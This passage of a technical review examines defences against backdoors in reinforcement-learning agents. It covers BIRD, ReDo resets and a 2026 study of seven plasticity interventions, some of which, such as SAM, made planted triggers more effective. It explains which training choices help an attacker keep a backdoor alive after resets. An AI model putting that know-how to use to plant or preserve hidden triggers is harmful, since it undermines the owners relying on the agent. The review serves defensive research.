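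*Plan2Cleanse*, by Chen, Chin and colleagues, reports a separate, smaller test of BIRD. In Pong, BIRD raised the score with the trigger present from 0.033 to 0.960, close to the clean score of 1.000. In Breakout, it raised the score from 16.25 to 19.90, only about half of the way back to the 22.93 that the undefended agent scored without the trigger. The researchers gave BIRD 30,000 to 50,000 steps of experience to match the budgets of other methods, and more retraining might have helped. The averages and spreads reported for BIRD are identical with and without the trigger, so either the trigger had completely lost its effect or one set of measurements appears twice.

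BIRD's detection test has worked less well on teams of agents. *BLAST* (2025) attacks a StarCraft team through a single backdoored member. The test detected this backdoor in only two of nine combinations of map and learning algorithm, though it was run with a different threshold from the original −0.9. A team-mate's harmful behaviour may reduce the reward gradually, whereas BIRD's test checks for a sudden collapse.

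In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, SHINE recovered more performance than BIRD against every type of attack, but it took nearly seven hours in total. BIRD took 12 minutes to search for the trigger and just over an hour to retrain. However, Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even with its official code and advice from its first author.

### Least active or most active?

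ReDo selects the neurons that are least active on ordinary data, and BIRD selects those that are most active under the trigger. A neuron's activity on clean and triggered states therefore determines which method resets it:

| On clean states | On triggered states | ReDo | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Highly active | Resets it | Resets it |
| Active | Highly active | Keeps it | Resets it |
| Idle | Idle | Resets it | Keeps it |
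| Active | Idle | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Both methods reset a backdoor neuron that is idle until the trigger appears, like the fifth neuron in the earlier five-neuron example. Only BIRD can reset a neuron that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. Both would miss a backdoor that works by switching an active neuron off.

BIRD resets a fixed number of the most active neurons, including some that have nothing to do with the backdoor. In a hidden layer of 64 neurons, like those in Ma and colleagues' agents, 10 to 30 neurons would be 16% to 47% of the layer, and the agent would probably need many of them for its normal task. Repeatedly resetting the most active neurons ruined Sokar and colleagues' Atari agents, but BIRD resets them only once and then retrains the agent, using the old policy as a guide.

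BIRD uses a reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to reset, then trains the agent to act well when that trigger is present. ReDo does neither, so BIRD's success is not evidence that ReDo removes backdoors. Ma and colleagues describe any damage ReDo does to backdoor neurons as inadvertent.

BIRD's failures are not evidence against ReDo either. BIRD missed the backdoor that Vyas and colleagues built, apparently because it could not find the trigger. ReDo doesn't need the trigger, and it might reset the neurons involved because Vyas and colleagues designed their edited weights to stay dormant on ordinary inputs. One could measure how far the two methods overlap in practice by counting how many of the neurons that BIRD resets have a dormancy score below ReDo's threshold on clean states.

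## Seven plasticity methods tested against backdoors (2026)

Ma and colleagues presented *Angel or Demon* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The study tested whether ReDo and six other plasticity interventions, which keep an agent able to learn, make it easier or harder to backdoor. In every run, the intervention was therefore active while the attacker was planting the backdoor. The study did not test ReDo as a way to clean an agent that already has one.

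### The seven interventions

**Shrink and Perturb** comes from Ash and Adams, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), who studied networks whose training data arrive in instalments. Each time new data arrive, their method shrinks all weights towards zero and adds a little random noise. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) gives the rule as

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

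where θ stands for the network's weights, $\theta_{\text{init}}$ for those of a fresh random network, and λ and γ lie between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues apply the rule at every network update, so λ has to be very close to 1 or the agent would forget everything. If λ were 0.999, a weight that training did nothing to maintain would shrink to 37% of its value after 1,000 updates, apart from the noise.

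**Weight clipping** sets a limit on the size of each weight. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, move any weight outside the permitted range back to its nearest end after every update:

$$w \leftarrow \min\left(\max(w, -\kappa s),\ \kappa s\right)$$

Here s is the largest weight the layer can have at the start of training, and κ (for example, 2) determines how far weights may grow beyond it. Elsayed and colleagues tested clipping on PPO agents with two hidden layers of 64 Tanh neurons, very similar to those in the backdoor study. During long training on several simulated robots, the agents got worse without clipping but could keep improving with it.

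**Weight decay** adds a penalty on large weights to the training error L:

$$L_{\text{decay}} = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, which is very mild. For a weight of 0.2, the penalty changes the gradient by 0.000004.

**Spectral normalisation** divides a layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}$$

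After this division, the matrix cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. Ma and colleagues use it only at the network's first layer.

**Layer normalisation** rescales the summed inputs $z_i$ of a layer's neurons, separately for each state, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$:

$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma_i\,\frac{z_i - \text{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(z) + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i$$

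The small constant ε prevents division by zero. According to Klein and colleagues, layer and spectral normalisation both reduce the number of dormant neurons, and spectral normalisation does so more effectively than ReDo.

**Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** looks for weights in flat parts of the loss landscape. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to help networks perform well on new data. Each step first computes the gradient g at the current weights. It then looks a small distance ρ away, in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and uses the gradient from that point to update the original weights:

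$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

where η is the step size. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

The version of **ReDo** tested here differs slightly from the original. Sokar and colleagues reset every neuron with a dormancy score at or below the threshold τ, which may be none or many. Ma and colleagues instead reset a small number of the most dormant neurons in each layer at fixed intervals, even if every neuron in the layer is useful.

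This version should be good at detecting a backdoor neuron that is idle on clean states. In the earlier five-neuron example, the backdoor neuron has the lowest score in its layer unless at least 2% of states contain the trigger, and the attackers in this study poisoned at most 0.4% of the data.

A backdoor in a Tanh network could also sit in a neuron that looks very active. Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Hadamard Representation*, trained DQN agents with Tanh on eight Atari games and found that about 40% of the neurons they examined stayed near 1 or −1 whatever the input. ReDo resets neurons with low dormancy scores, but these saturated neurons have high ones. A neuron that switched from 1 to −1 when the trigger appeared could therefore carry a backdoor without ReDo ever selecting it.

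### How the study worked

Ma and colleagues used nine tasks. Four were classic control problems (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum), two were physics simulations (Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker), and three were simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah). They designed 47 backdoor tasks for these: 26 for classic control, 12 for physics and 9 for robots. Each backdoor links a false sensor reading to a target action. The agent had to learn one such link in 27 of these tasks and two to four in the other 20.

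They ran every backdoor task with four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR), eight intervention settings (the seven methods and no intervention), both injection settings and three random seeds:

$$47 \times 4 \times 8 \times 2 \times 3 = 9{,}024 \text{ runs}$$

ReDo accounts for 1,128 of these runs. All of them used PPO and small Tanh networks.

Ma and colleagues modified the published attacks. To give all four the same triggers, they removed the part of BadRL that adapts the trigger, which may have weakened BadRL. They also let every attack alter recorded actions, because an agent with continuous actions may rarely try the target action on its own.

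For continuous actions, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's action was within 0.05 of the target action, or within 0.1 in Bipedal Walker. This is a strict test for the robots, where the target is full torque on every joint. If a trigger produced most of that torque but not all of it, the attack would count as a failure even if the robot fell over.

Ma and colleagues also trained agents without poisoning, to see whether the interventions affected ordinary performance. BTP was 0.989 with no intervention and 0.979 with ReDo, and none of the seven methods changed it by more than 0.012. The methods therefore did little harm but brought no clear benefit, so loss of plasticity was probably not limiting these agents' performance.

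### ReDo compared with no intervention

The table gives averages over the four attacks:

| Injection | Tasks | ASR, none | ASR, ReDo | BTP, none | BTP, ReDo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Classic control | 0.698 ± 0.151 | 0.689 ± 0.164 | 0.971 ± 0.072 | 0.975 ± 0.056 |
| From scratch | Physics | 0.608 ± 0.190 | 0.595 ± 0.198 | 0.965 ± 0.052 | 0.987 ± 0.018 |
| From scratch | Robots | 0.595 ± 0.078 | 0.500 ± 0.112 | 0.867 ± 0.110 | 0.829 ± 0.156 |
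| Post-training | Classic control | 0.736 ± 0.185 | 0.736 ± 0.198 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.984 ± 0.030 |
| Post-training | Physics | 0.234 ± 0.173 | 0.213 ± 0.185 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Post-training | Robots | 0.178 ± 0.157 | 0.152 ± 0.125 | 0.745 ± 0.230 | 0.605 ± 0.309 |

ReDo had little effect on ASR in five of the six rows. In the sixth, injection from scratch on the robots, ASR fell by almost 0.1, though half of all trigger occurrences still produced the target action. Every attack in that row became less successful, with UNIDOOR's ASR, for example, dropping from 0.888 to 0.728.

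The ± figures are averages of the spreads for the four attacks. They seem to include differences between tasks, so they are not margins of error for the averages. In the physics tasks, for example, BadRL's post-training ASR with no intervention was 0.277 ± 0.271, which would fit an attack that worked about half the time in Lunar Lander and almost never in Bipedal Walker. A better test would compare runs with and without ReDo for the same task, attack and seed, but Ma and colleagues report group averages.

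They conclude that interventions have a larger effect in post-training injection than in injection from scratch. For ReDo, this holds for BTP but not ASR. With the nine tasks weighted equally, which reproduces the ASR percentages they report for other interventions, ReDo lowered ASR by about 6% from scratch and 3% after training. These are relative reductions, so an ASR of 0.50 would fall to about 0.47 from scratch and 0.485 after training.

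The post-training average for the robots also hides opposite effects:

| Attack | ASR, none | ASR, ReDo | BTP, none | BTP, ReDo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.344 ± 0.311 | 0.454 ± 0.349 | 0.722 ± 0.280 | 0.547 ± 0.339 |
| BadRL | 0.005 ± 0.006 | 0.005 ± 0.007 | 0.833 ± 0.217 | 0.656 ± 0.284 |
| SleeperNets | 0.099 ± 0.102 | 0.133 ± 0.117 | 0.707 ± 0.164 | 0.641 ± 0.247 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.264 ± 0.210 | 0.017 ± 0.027 | 0.716 ± 0.258 | 0.578 ± 0.364 |

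ReDo lowered the average ASR only because of its effect on UNIDOOR. Across the other three attacks, the average rose from 0.149 to 0.197. ReDo protected agents almost fully from UNIDOOR but left them slightly more exposed to two of the other attacks.

The way UNIDOOR chooses its rewards may explain the difference. In the UNIDOOR paper, Ma and colleagues found that a larger altered reward strengthens the backdoor but harms ordinary performance, and the attack adjusts the reward during training to balance the two. If resets already lower the agent's performance, UNIDOOR may reduce the reward until it is too small to plant the backdoor. TrojDRL's rewards are fixed, so they would not shrink. This is only a guess, but it fits the robot results, where UNIDOOR's post-training ASR fell with every intervention except SAM.

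### Did the resets cause the changes?

Weight decay provides a useful comparison, because at such a mild setting it should do almost nothing. In the physics tasks, with injection from scratch, its results match those with no intervention to three decimal places for three of the four attacks. On the robots, however, it appears to have changed ASR and BTP almost exactly as much as ReDo did:

| Robots | No intervention | Weight decay | ReDo |
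|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, from scratch | 0.595 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| BTP, from scratch | 0.867 | 0.834 | 0.829 |
| ASR, post-training | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.152 |
| BTP, post-training | 0.745 | 0.611 | 0.605 |

The runs without an intervention may have turned out unusually well for the attacker, which would make every other method appear to lower both numbers. This is a simpler explanation than that resetting neurons and a tiny penalty on weights happened to have the same effect for different reasons.

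The study's figures for these runs are also inconsistent. With no intervention, the main results give a BTP of 0.745 and an ASR of 0.178, but the per-robot post-training results in a separate table average about 0.59 and 0.159 across robots and attacks. Compared with these lower figures, ReDo's BTP of 0.605 and ASR of 0.152 would amount to no effect.

The discrepancy comes from TrojDRL and BadRL. The two tables agree for SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, where BTP was still lower with ReDo than without it. But BTP was also lower with weight decay, so these results do not show that resets caused the reduction.

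For the physics tasks, the ASR of SleeperNets from scratch with no intervention is 0.620 in one table and 0.460 in another. Using the lower figure reduces the group's average ASR from 0.608 to 0.568. ReDo's average of 0.595 falls between these two averages, so it is uncertain whether ReDo raises or lowers ASR.

The only sizeable reduction in ASR attributable to ReDo itself was against UNIDOOR on the robots, where ASR was 0.017 with ReDo and 0.090 with weight decay, based on 27 runs per method. Against SleeperNets, weight decay did better, with an ASR of 0.006 compared with 0.133 for ReDo.

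### The other interventions

The next table gives the post-training results for all seven methods, with ASR first and BTP second:

| Intervention | Classic control | Physics | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 0.726 / 1.000 | 0.195 / 1.000 | 0.108 / 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 / 0.871 | 0.276 / 0.873 | 0.096 / 0.544 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.631 / 0.988 | 0.243 / 0.998 | 0.157 / 0.565 |
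| Weight decay | 0.720 / 1.000 | 0.251 / 1.000 | 0.163 / 0.611 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 / 0.912 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.125 / 0.568 |
| ReDo | 0.736 / 0.984 | 0.213 / 1.000 | 0.152 / 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 / 1.000 | 0.295 / 1.000 | 0.326 / 0.814 |

Weight clipping had the largest effect, lowering ASR by 17% on average. It also harmed ordinary performance the most, and it raised ASR in the physics tasks. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that clipping would do little harm to large networks, because their weights need to change only slightly. The small networks in this study may have had less room to adapt.

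SAM stands out because it made the attacks on robots more successful while BTP also rose. Most of the increase came from TrojDRL, whose ASR rose from 0.344 to 0.778, while UNIDOOR's rose from 0.264 to 0.384. A baseline error is unlikely to explain this, since ASR with SAM was also about twice as high as with any other intervention. In the classic control tasks, though, SAM slightly lowered ASR for all four attacks. Ma and colleagues describe SAM as the only intervention that makes backdoors worse, which is true of the overall pattern but not of every task.

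On the robots, none of the seven methods lowered TrojDRL's post-training attack success rate. Six raised it, and weight clipping left it unchanged at 0.344.

With injection from scratch, most effects were smaller. Layer normalisation had the largest, reducing ASR by 9% on average, but it lowered BTP by more than 30% in Acrobot and MountainCar, where the agent seldom receives a reward. SAM left ASR almost unchanged.

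Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller test with two other algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG, which learn from a replay memory. The agents played two games against opponents, and UNIDOOR was the only attack. Here layer normalisation was much more effective during injection from scratch:

| Algorithm and game | ASR, none | ASR, layer normalisation | BTP, none | BTP, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
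| DDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.665 | 0.212 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| DDPG, WorldComm | 0.549 | 0.185 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MADDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.654 | 0.007 | 0.958 | 0.849 |
| MADDPG, WorldComm | 0.497 | 0.104 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In three of the four rows, the backdoor became far weaker and the agent played as well as before. These are the clearest protective effects in the study. With DDPG, they disappeared when the backdoor was injected after training. In Predator-Prey, ASR was then 0.417 with layer normalisation and 0.405 without it. With MADDPG, the post-training attack almost never succeeded, even without an intervention, so there was little to reduce.

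The effect of an intervention can therefore depend heavily on the learning algorithm. This test did not include ReDo, which helped learning most with DQN, another algorithm with a replay memory. ReDo's effect on backdoors in such agents is still unknown.

### What counts as mitigation?

Ma and colleagues say that every intervention except SAM mitigates backdoors to some degree. They measure an attack's effectiveness by ASR and its stealth by BTP, and they count a fall in either as a weaker attack.

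For BTP, this makes sense from the attacker's point of view, because a customer may reject an agent that performs badly. In post-training injection the original agent is public, so a careful customer could compare it with the agent they were given. But the defence is hardly successful, because the owner loses a working agent.

In a follow-up test, Ma and colleagues tried five limits for weight clipping against TrojDRL in the physics tasks. Without clipping, ASR was 0.184 and BTP was 1.000. At all five limits, ASR was higher (0.238 to 0.311) and BTP was lower (0.832 to 0.909). They conclude that weight clipping "stably mitigates" the attack, but a user would have an agent that performs worse and responds to the trigger more often. The agent might still pass inspection if it reached nine tenths of its target performance.

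A few of the post-training results with PPO meet the defender's goal of lowering ASR without reducing BTP, although the differences are small compared with the spreads. In the physics tasks, layer normalisation reduced ASR from 0.234 to 0.178 and left BTP at 1.000. In classic control, SAM, the method that the study warns about, reduced ASR from 0.736 to 0.684 with no loss of BTP. ReDo's best such result was a reduction in ASR of 0.021 in the physics tasks.

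It is also unclear whether the drops in BTP come from the backdoor or from the interventions. Ma and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the two interact, because the interventions hardly affected BTP when there was no poisoning. But that check appears to cover only agents trained from scratch. Introducing an intervention into a finished agent could be more disruptive. Ma and colleagues point out that finished agents have larger weights, so clipping cuts more of them. Separating the two causes would require continuing to train finished agents on clean experience with each intervention switched on.

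Some of the undefended agents performed too poorly for anyone to deploy, whatever their ASR. On Hopper, post-training injection with TrojDRL and no intervention left a BTP of 0.023, barely better than acting at random. BadRL left 0.042.

In a summary for general readers, Ma and colleagues make a more modest claim, that most of the methods provide "a slight shield against attacks". Even this may overstate how much ReDo helps.

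### Preventing a backdoor and removing one

With injection from scratch, poisoned experience can rebuild the backdoor after each reset, so the final ASR measures how well the attack withstands repeated resets, not how a reset affects a backdoor after poisoning stops. ReDo's weak results during injection therefore don't show that it would fail as a cleaning step.

Strong results from running ReDo during training would not show that it can erase a backdoor an agent has already learned. UNIDOOR's ASR of 0.017 on the robots means only that agents barely learned the backdoor while ReDo was running. Repeated resets may even favour backdoors that are hard to remove. If a nearly idle neuron links the trigger to the target action, the next reset breaks the link. A link through neurons that stay active survives, and ReDo would also leave those neurons alone in a finished agent.

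In post-training injection, the attacker can switch ReDo off. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker may still keep the provider's interventions, or add new ones, to try to preserve BTP. But an attacker can measure ASR and BTP with and without ReDo and publish the better agent. The results from training from scratch are more relevant to a provider who wants protection, because the attacker has no such choice there. In those runs, ReDo's largest reduction in ASR was no bigger than that of the very mild weight decay.

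A direct test of removal would need few new agents, because the study already produced 1,128 poisoned agents with no intervention. Researchers could take those in which the backdoor works, score their neurons on clean states, reset the most dormant neurons once, and measure ASR and BTP immediately and again after some clean training. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons in copies of these agents would show whether dormancy is a good way to identify the neurons that carry the backdoor.

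## Why the methods weaken or strengthen backdoors (2026)

Ma and colleagues explain their results with three mechanisms. Clipping and resets break the weights that carry a backdoor, normalisation makes the backdoor share weights with the ordinary task, and SAM strengthens the part of the training signal that teaches the backdoor. They support these explanations with measurements of the agents' networks, and they also give a theorem for SAM.

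### What they measured

Weight magnitude is the root mean square of all N weights in the network's linear layers:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Effective rank here describes a weight matrix, whereas Kumar and colleagues used the term for an agent's features. Ma and colleagues take the singular values of the second-to-last layer, divide each by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and compute

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

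A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If one value instead makes up 97% of the sum and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the training error in one direction. To estimate the largest, Ma and colleagues start from a random direction v, then repeatedly multiply it by H and rescale the result. This turns v towards the direction of strongest curvature, where $v^\top H v$ gives the sharpness.

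Compared with clean training, backdoor attacks widened the gap between the highest and lowest values by 19% for effective rank, 99% for weight magnitude and 635% for sharpness. These gaps depend on the most extreme values, so they are a poor measure of how a typical backdoored agent differs from a clean one.

To compare interventions, Ma and colleagues ranked the eight settings from 1 to 8 on each backdoor task and averaged the ranks. This stops tasks with huge values from dominating, but it also counts a negligible difference as much as a large one. The sharpness ranks may also be flawed, because the estimate finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative, and the ranking treats smaller values as flatter. Unless the researchers took absolute values first, a landscape with strong negative curvature would rank as flatter than a level one.

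### Breaking the weights that carry a backdoor

In one comparison, a backdoored agent had a few unusually large weights in the second layer of its policy network, and a clean agent did not. Ma and colleagues infer that the backdoor relies on a few connections and is therefore easier to disrupt than performance on the ordinary task, which relies on many.

Research on image classifiers supports the link between backdoors and large weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation, a quantity called trigger-activated change (TAC). For neuron k, with x a clean input and $\tilde{x}$ the same input with the trigger,

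$$\text{TAC}_k = \mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x) - h_k(\tilde{x})|$$

Across ten attacks, neurons with larger weights tended to have a higher TAC.

Ma and colleagues argue that after clipping, the agent has to rebuild the backdoor and the ordinary task at the same time, and the two compete for the same weights. A new agent has mostly small weights, so clipping cuts few of them, and its network is still flexible enough to rebuild quickly. A fully trained agent has larger weights, and the attacker has to fit the backdoor into connections that already serve the task. The researchers use this difference to explain why interventions have larger effects in post-training injection, although for ReDo that pattern held only for BTP.

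They also use the small size of the backdoor to explain why BTP reacted more strongly than the attack success rate (ASR). The task needs many weights to work together, whereas the agent can rebuild a few backdoor connections quickly. But if a backdoor is easy to break and easy to repair, the mechanism does not predict whether ASR will fall. Clipping lowered post-training ASR on average but raised it in the physics tasks.

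If the backdoor and the task compete, fitting the trigger to the state should reduce the conflict and make interventions matter less. Ma and colleagues restored the part of BadRL that does this fitting. They report that in the physics tasks, clipping then lowered ASR by 0.045, compared with 0.075 without fitted triggers. However, this comparison may be mislabelled, because the clipping figures without fitted triggers are identical to those for Shrink and Perturb in the main results, where clipping raised BadRL's ASR from 0.277 to 0.292. With spectral normalisation, fitting the trigger increased the reduction from 0.004 to 0.016, the opposite of the expected effect, though both numbers are tiny.

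### Does ReDo reach the backdoor neurons?

The explanation for ReDo is that some dormant neurons also serve the backdoor, so resetting them may disrupt it. This is an inference from the pattern of weights. Ma and colleagues show weights from a clean agent, a backdoored agent and an agent with clipping, but they do not report which neurons ReDo reset or how those neurons responded to the trigger.

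Large weights do not make a neuron dormant. Suppose a Tanh neuron has one incoming weight of 3 and receives an input of 0.05 on clean states and 1 on triggered ones. Its output rises from 0.15 to 0.995, and ReDo might reset it because its output on clean states is fairly small. A second neuron with the same weight receives −1 on clean states and 1 on triggered ones, so its output goes from −0.995 to 0.995. Its TAC is 1.99, close to the maximum of 2, but ReDo would not reset it because it is saturated on clean states.

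Further training on clean states would hardly change the second neuron's incoming weights either, because the slope of Tanh at that output is only about 0.01. Such neurons may not recover on their own. Liu, Wu and colleagues followed 1,000 neurons that had very small gradients early in training, and none later rose above the threshold for an active neuron. A rule that selects neurons by gradient could catch backdoor neurons of this kind that ReDo misses.

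ReDo had no threshold in the backdoor study, so it could also reset neurons that the task needs. A fall in ASR might then come from general disruption of the network.

Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that idle neurons are often the wrong target. When Zhu and colleagues pruned the neurons least active on clean images, without fine-tuning, ASR stayed above 97% for seven of eight attacks, even though accuracy dropped to between 75% and 85%. Those networks were much larger than Ma and colleagues' agents and had a different design, so the result may not apply to those agents. The same measurement would settle the matter for agents if it compared every neuron's dormancy score on clean states with its TAC, to check whether the neurons with the highest TAC are among the most dormant.

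Even if they are, an attacker who does the further training can switch ReDo off, as Ma and colleagues accept.

### Aligning the backdoor with the task

Normalisation seems to work differently. To study it, Ma and colleagues compared the gradients that different states produce. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the training error on state i with respect to the policy network's weights, the normalised dot product of two states is

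$$\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_j \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. A small training step of size η on state i changes the error on state j by about $-\eta\,g_i \cdot g_j$, so if the dot product is zero, training on one state leaves the error on the other roughly unchanged.

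In an example with 64 states, one of which contained the trigger, the products between the triggered state and the others were close to 0 without an intervention and approached 1 with spectral normalisation. Ma and colleagues conclude that the backdoor had moved from a few separate connections to many that it shared with the task. They argue that shared connections are harder to keep stable because the agent's training data keep changing, so the backdoor works less reliably. They think weight decay and layer normalisation act similarly. Layer normalisation also made the network's activations on the triggered state more like those on clean states.

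But alignment alone should help the attacker, because when two gradients point the same way, a step that reduces the error on one state also reduces it on the other. The explanation therefore depends on shared connections being unstable, which the gradient comparison doesn't measure.

The evidence from effective rank has a similar gap. Spectral normalisation had the best average position on this measure, 1.81 out of 8, and Ma and colleagues say it gives small singular values more relative importance. But dividing a matrix by its largest singular value scales all its singular values by the same factor, so the shares $p_k$ and the effective rank stay the same. Ma and colleagues also normalised the first layer but measured the rank in the second-to-last layer. Any increase must have come from how the rest of the network trained in response.

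### How SAM could strengthen a backdoor

SAM reduced the sharpness of backdoored agents to an average of 2.11% of its previous level, but it made attacks on the robots more successful. Ma and colleagues attribute this to SAM's search for steep directions in the loss landscape before each update. Triggered states create such directions because they are rare and come with unusually large rewards, and SAM gives these directions more influence. The agent then learns the backdoor quickly and reaches a flat region, where later changes to the weights have little effect on the backdoor.

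Their theorem compares a single SAM update with an ordinary one. Let g be the average gradient of a batch and $\bar{H}$ its average Hessian. An ordinary update moves the weights by −ηg, while SAM moves them by approximately

$$-\eta\left(g + \rho\,\frac{\bar{H} g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

where ρ is the distance SAM looks ahead. The theorem gives one triggered state slightly more weight in the batch and calculates how much further the update then moves in the backdoor's direction, $u_b$. It rests on three assumptions:

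- All triggered states have gradients in the same direction, $u_b$.
- The batch gradient is $g = \beta u_b + r$, where β is positive and r, the part from clean states, is perpendicular to $u_b$ and not zero.
- The direction $u_b$ is an eigenvector of $\bar{H}$ with positive curvature $\lambda_b$, and the Hessian does not link it to r.

Under these assumptions, SAM multiplies the triggered state's influence by

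$$1 + \frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^3}$$

Suppose the backdoor part of the gradient has length 0.3 and the clean part 0.4, so that g has length 0.5. With ρ = 0.01 and a curvature of 50, the factor is 1 + 0.01 × 50 × 0.16 / 0.125 = 1.64. With a curvature of 1, it is only 1.013.

The theorem does not show that the backdoor gains more than the task. If the clean part also lies along an eigenvector, with curvature $\lambda_c$, the same calculation multiplies it by $1 + \rho\lambda_c\beta^2/\lVert g \rVert^3$. In the example, this factor is 1.36 for a curvature of 50 but 1.72 for a curvature of 100, in which case SAM would favour the task. The result therefore depends on how sharply the landscape curves in the backdoor's direction compared with the task's. Ma and colleagues argue that strong curvature in the backdoor's direction is plausible, but they do not measure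 it.

The theorem isn't specific to finished agents, so it also doesn't explain why SAM left ASR almost unchanged when the attacker planted the backdoor from scratch. It doesn't explain the slight fall in post-training ASR in the classic control tasks either.

A test with different values of ρ partly supports it. Against TrojDRL in the physics tasks, post-training ASR was 0.184 without SAM, 0.305 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.403 at ρ = 0.03. It fell to 0.291 at ρ = 0.05, although the factor in the theorem keeps growing with ρ. The approximation holds only for small ρ, and some of these results varied a lot between runs.

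The results with DDPG and MADDPG fit the main finding better. With SAM, UNIDOOR's post-training ASR rose for both algorithms in both games, for example from 0.000 to 0.171 for MADDPG in Predator-Prey. With injection from scratch, ASR changed by less than 0.03 in every case, but BTP fell each time. Ma and colleagues think SAM lets the agent learn the backdoor so quickly that doing so interferes with learning the task.

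*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that SAM strengthens backdoors when the training data contain the trigger. In image classifiers trained on poisoned data, the neurons with the highest TAC reacted more to the trigger after training with SAM than after ordinary training, while neurons unrelated to the backdoor sometimes reacted less. A stronger backdoor makes poisoned images stand out more, so Zhang and colleagues train a classifier with SAM to find those images and remove them from the dataset. This raised the share of poisoned images that existing detection methods found by an average of 34.38%. Someone who trains an agent and keeps its experience might try the same, but the tests covered only images.

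SAM might also help attackers simply because it helps networks learn from new inputs. *PLASTIC* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) separated two kinds of plasticity in tests on CIFAR-10. SAM and layer normalisation mainly helped a network adapt to new images, while periodic layer resets mainly helped it adapt to changed labels. A false sensor reading is a new kind of input to an agent that has already been trained. If this explains SAM's effect, layer normalisation should help attackers too, but it lowered post-training ASR on the robots.

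### Why SAM can also remove backdoors

Zhu and colleagues used SAM for the opposite purpose, to remove existing backdoors from image classifiers. The crucial difference is that a defender who trains only on clean images supplies no triggered examples, so SAM has no backdoor gradient to amplify.

They fine-tuned classifiers on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. Averaged over ten attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.7% to 2.5%, compared with 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%. On the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset, ASR fell from 89.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy dropped by about four percentage points.

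Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because the network already classifies clean images well, so the gradients are small and the weights hardly change. Zhu and colleagues adapted SAM to perturb larger weights more. Training then most changes the neurons with large weights, which are more likely to serve the backdoor, and shrinks their weights.

Pruning idle neurons before SAM fine-tuning usually weakened the defence, raising the attack success rate (ASR) for six of eight attacks compared with SAM fine-tuning alone. For one attack that used correctly labelled images, the rate was 33.8% instead of 3.5%. Pruning may have reduced the network's capacity without removing the backdoor.

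SAM fine-tuning also has limits. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) tested it on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The fine-tuning lowered ASR to 0.9% for a small patch but only to 12.4% for a pattern blended into the whole image. That pattern was more visible than the one Zhu and colleagues used.

SAM could therefore harm or help an agent's owner, depending on when they use it. The experiments on agents support the warning against using SAM while an attacker can still influence the data, but they do not test SAM as a way to remove backdoors using experience known to be clean.

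### Combining interventions

Engineers often combine interventions, so Ma and colleagues tested five combinations in another 5,640 runs. One was a version of PLASTIC, which joins ReDo, layer normalisation and SAM. The table gives the post-training results:

| Tasks | ASR, none | ASR, SAM | ASR, PLASTIC | BTP, none | BTP, SAM | BTP, PLASTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.736 | 0.684 | 0.715 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
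| Physics | 0.234 | 0.295 | 0.229 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robots | 0.178 | 0.326 | 0.368 | 0.745 | 0.814 | 0.724 |

PLASTIC doubled ASR on the robots. Adding ReDo and layer normalisation did not cancel the effect of SAM, even though each had slightly lowered ASR when used alone. ASR did not rise similarly in the other two groups, or in any group when the attacker planted the backdoor from scratch.

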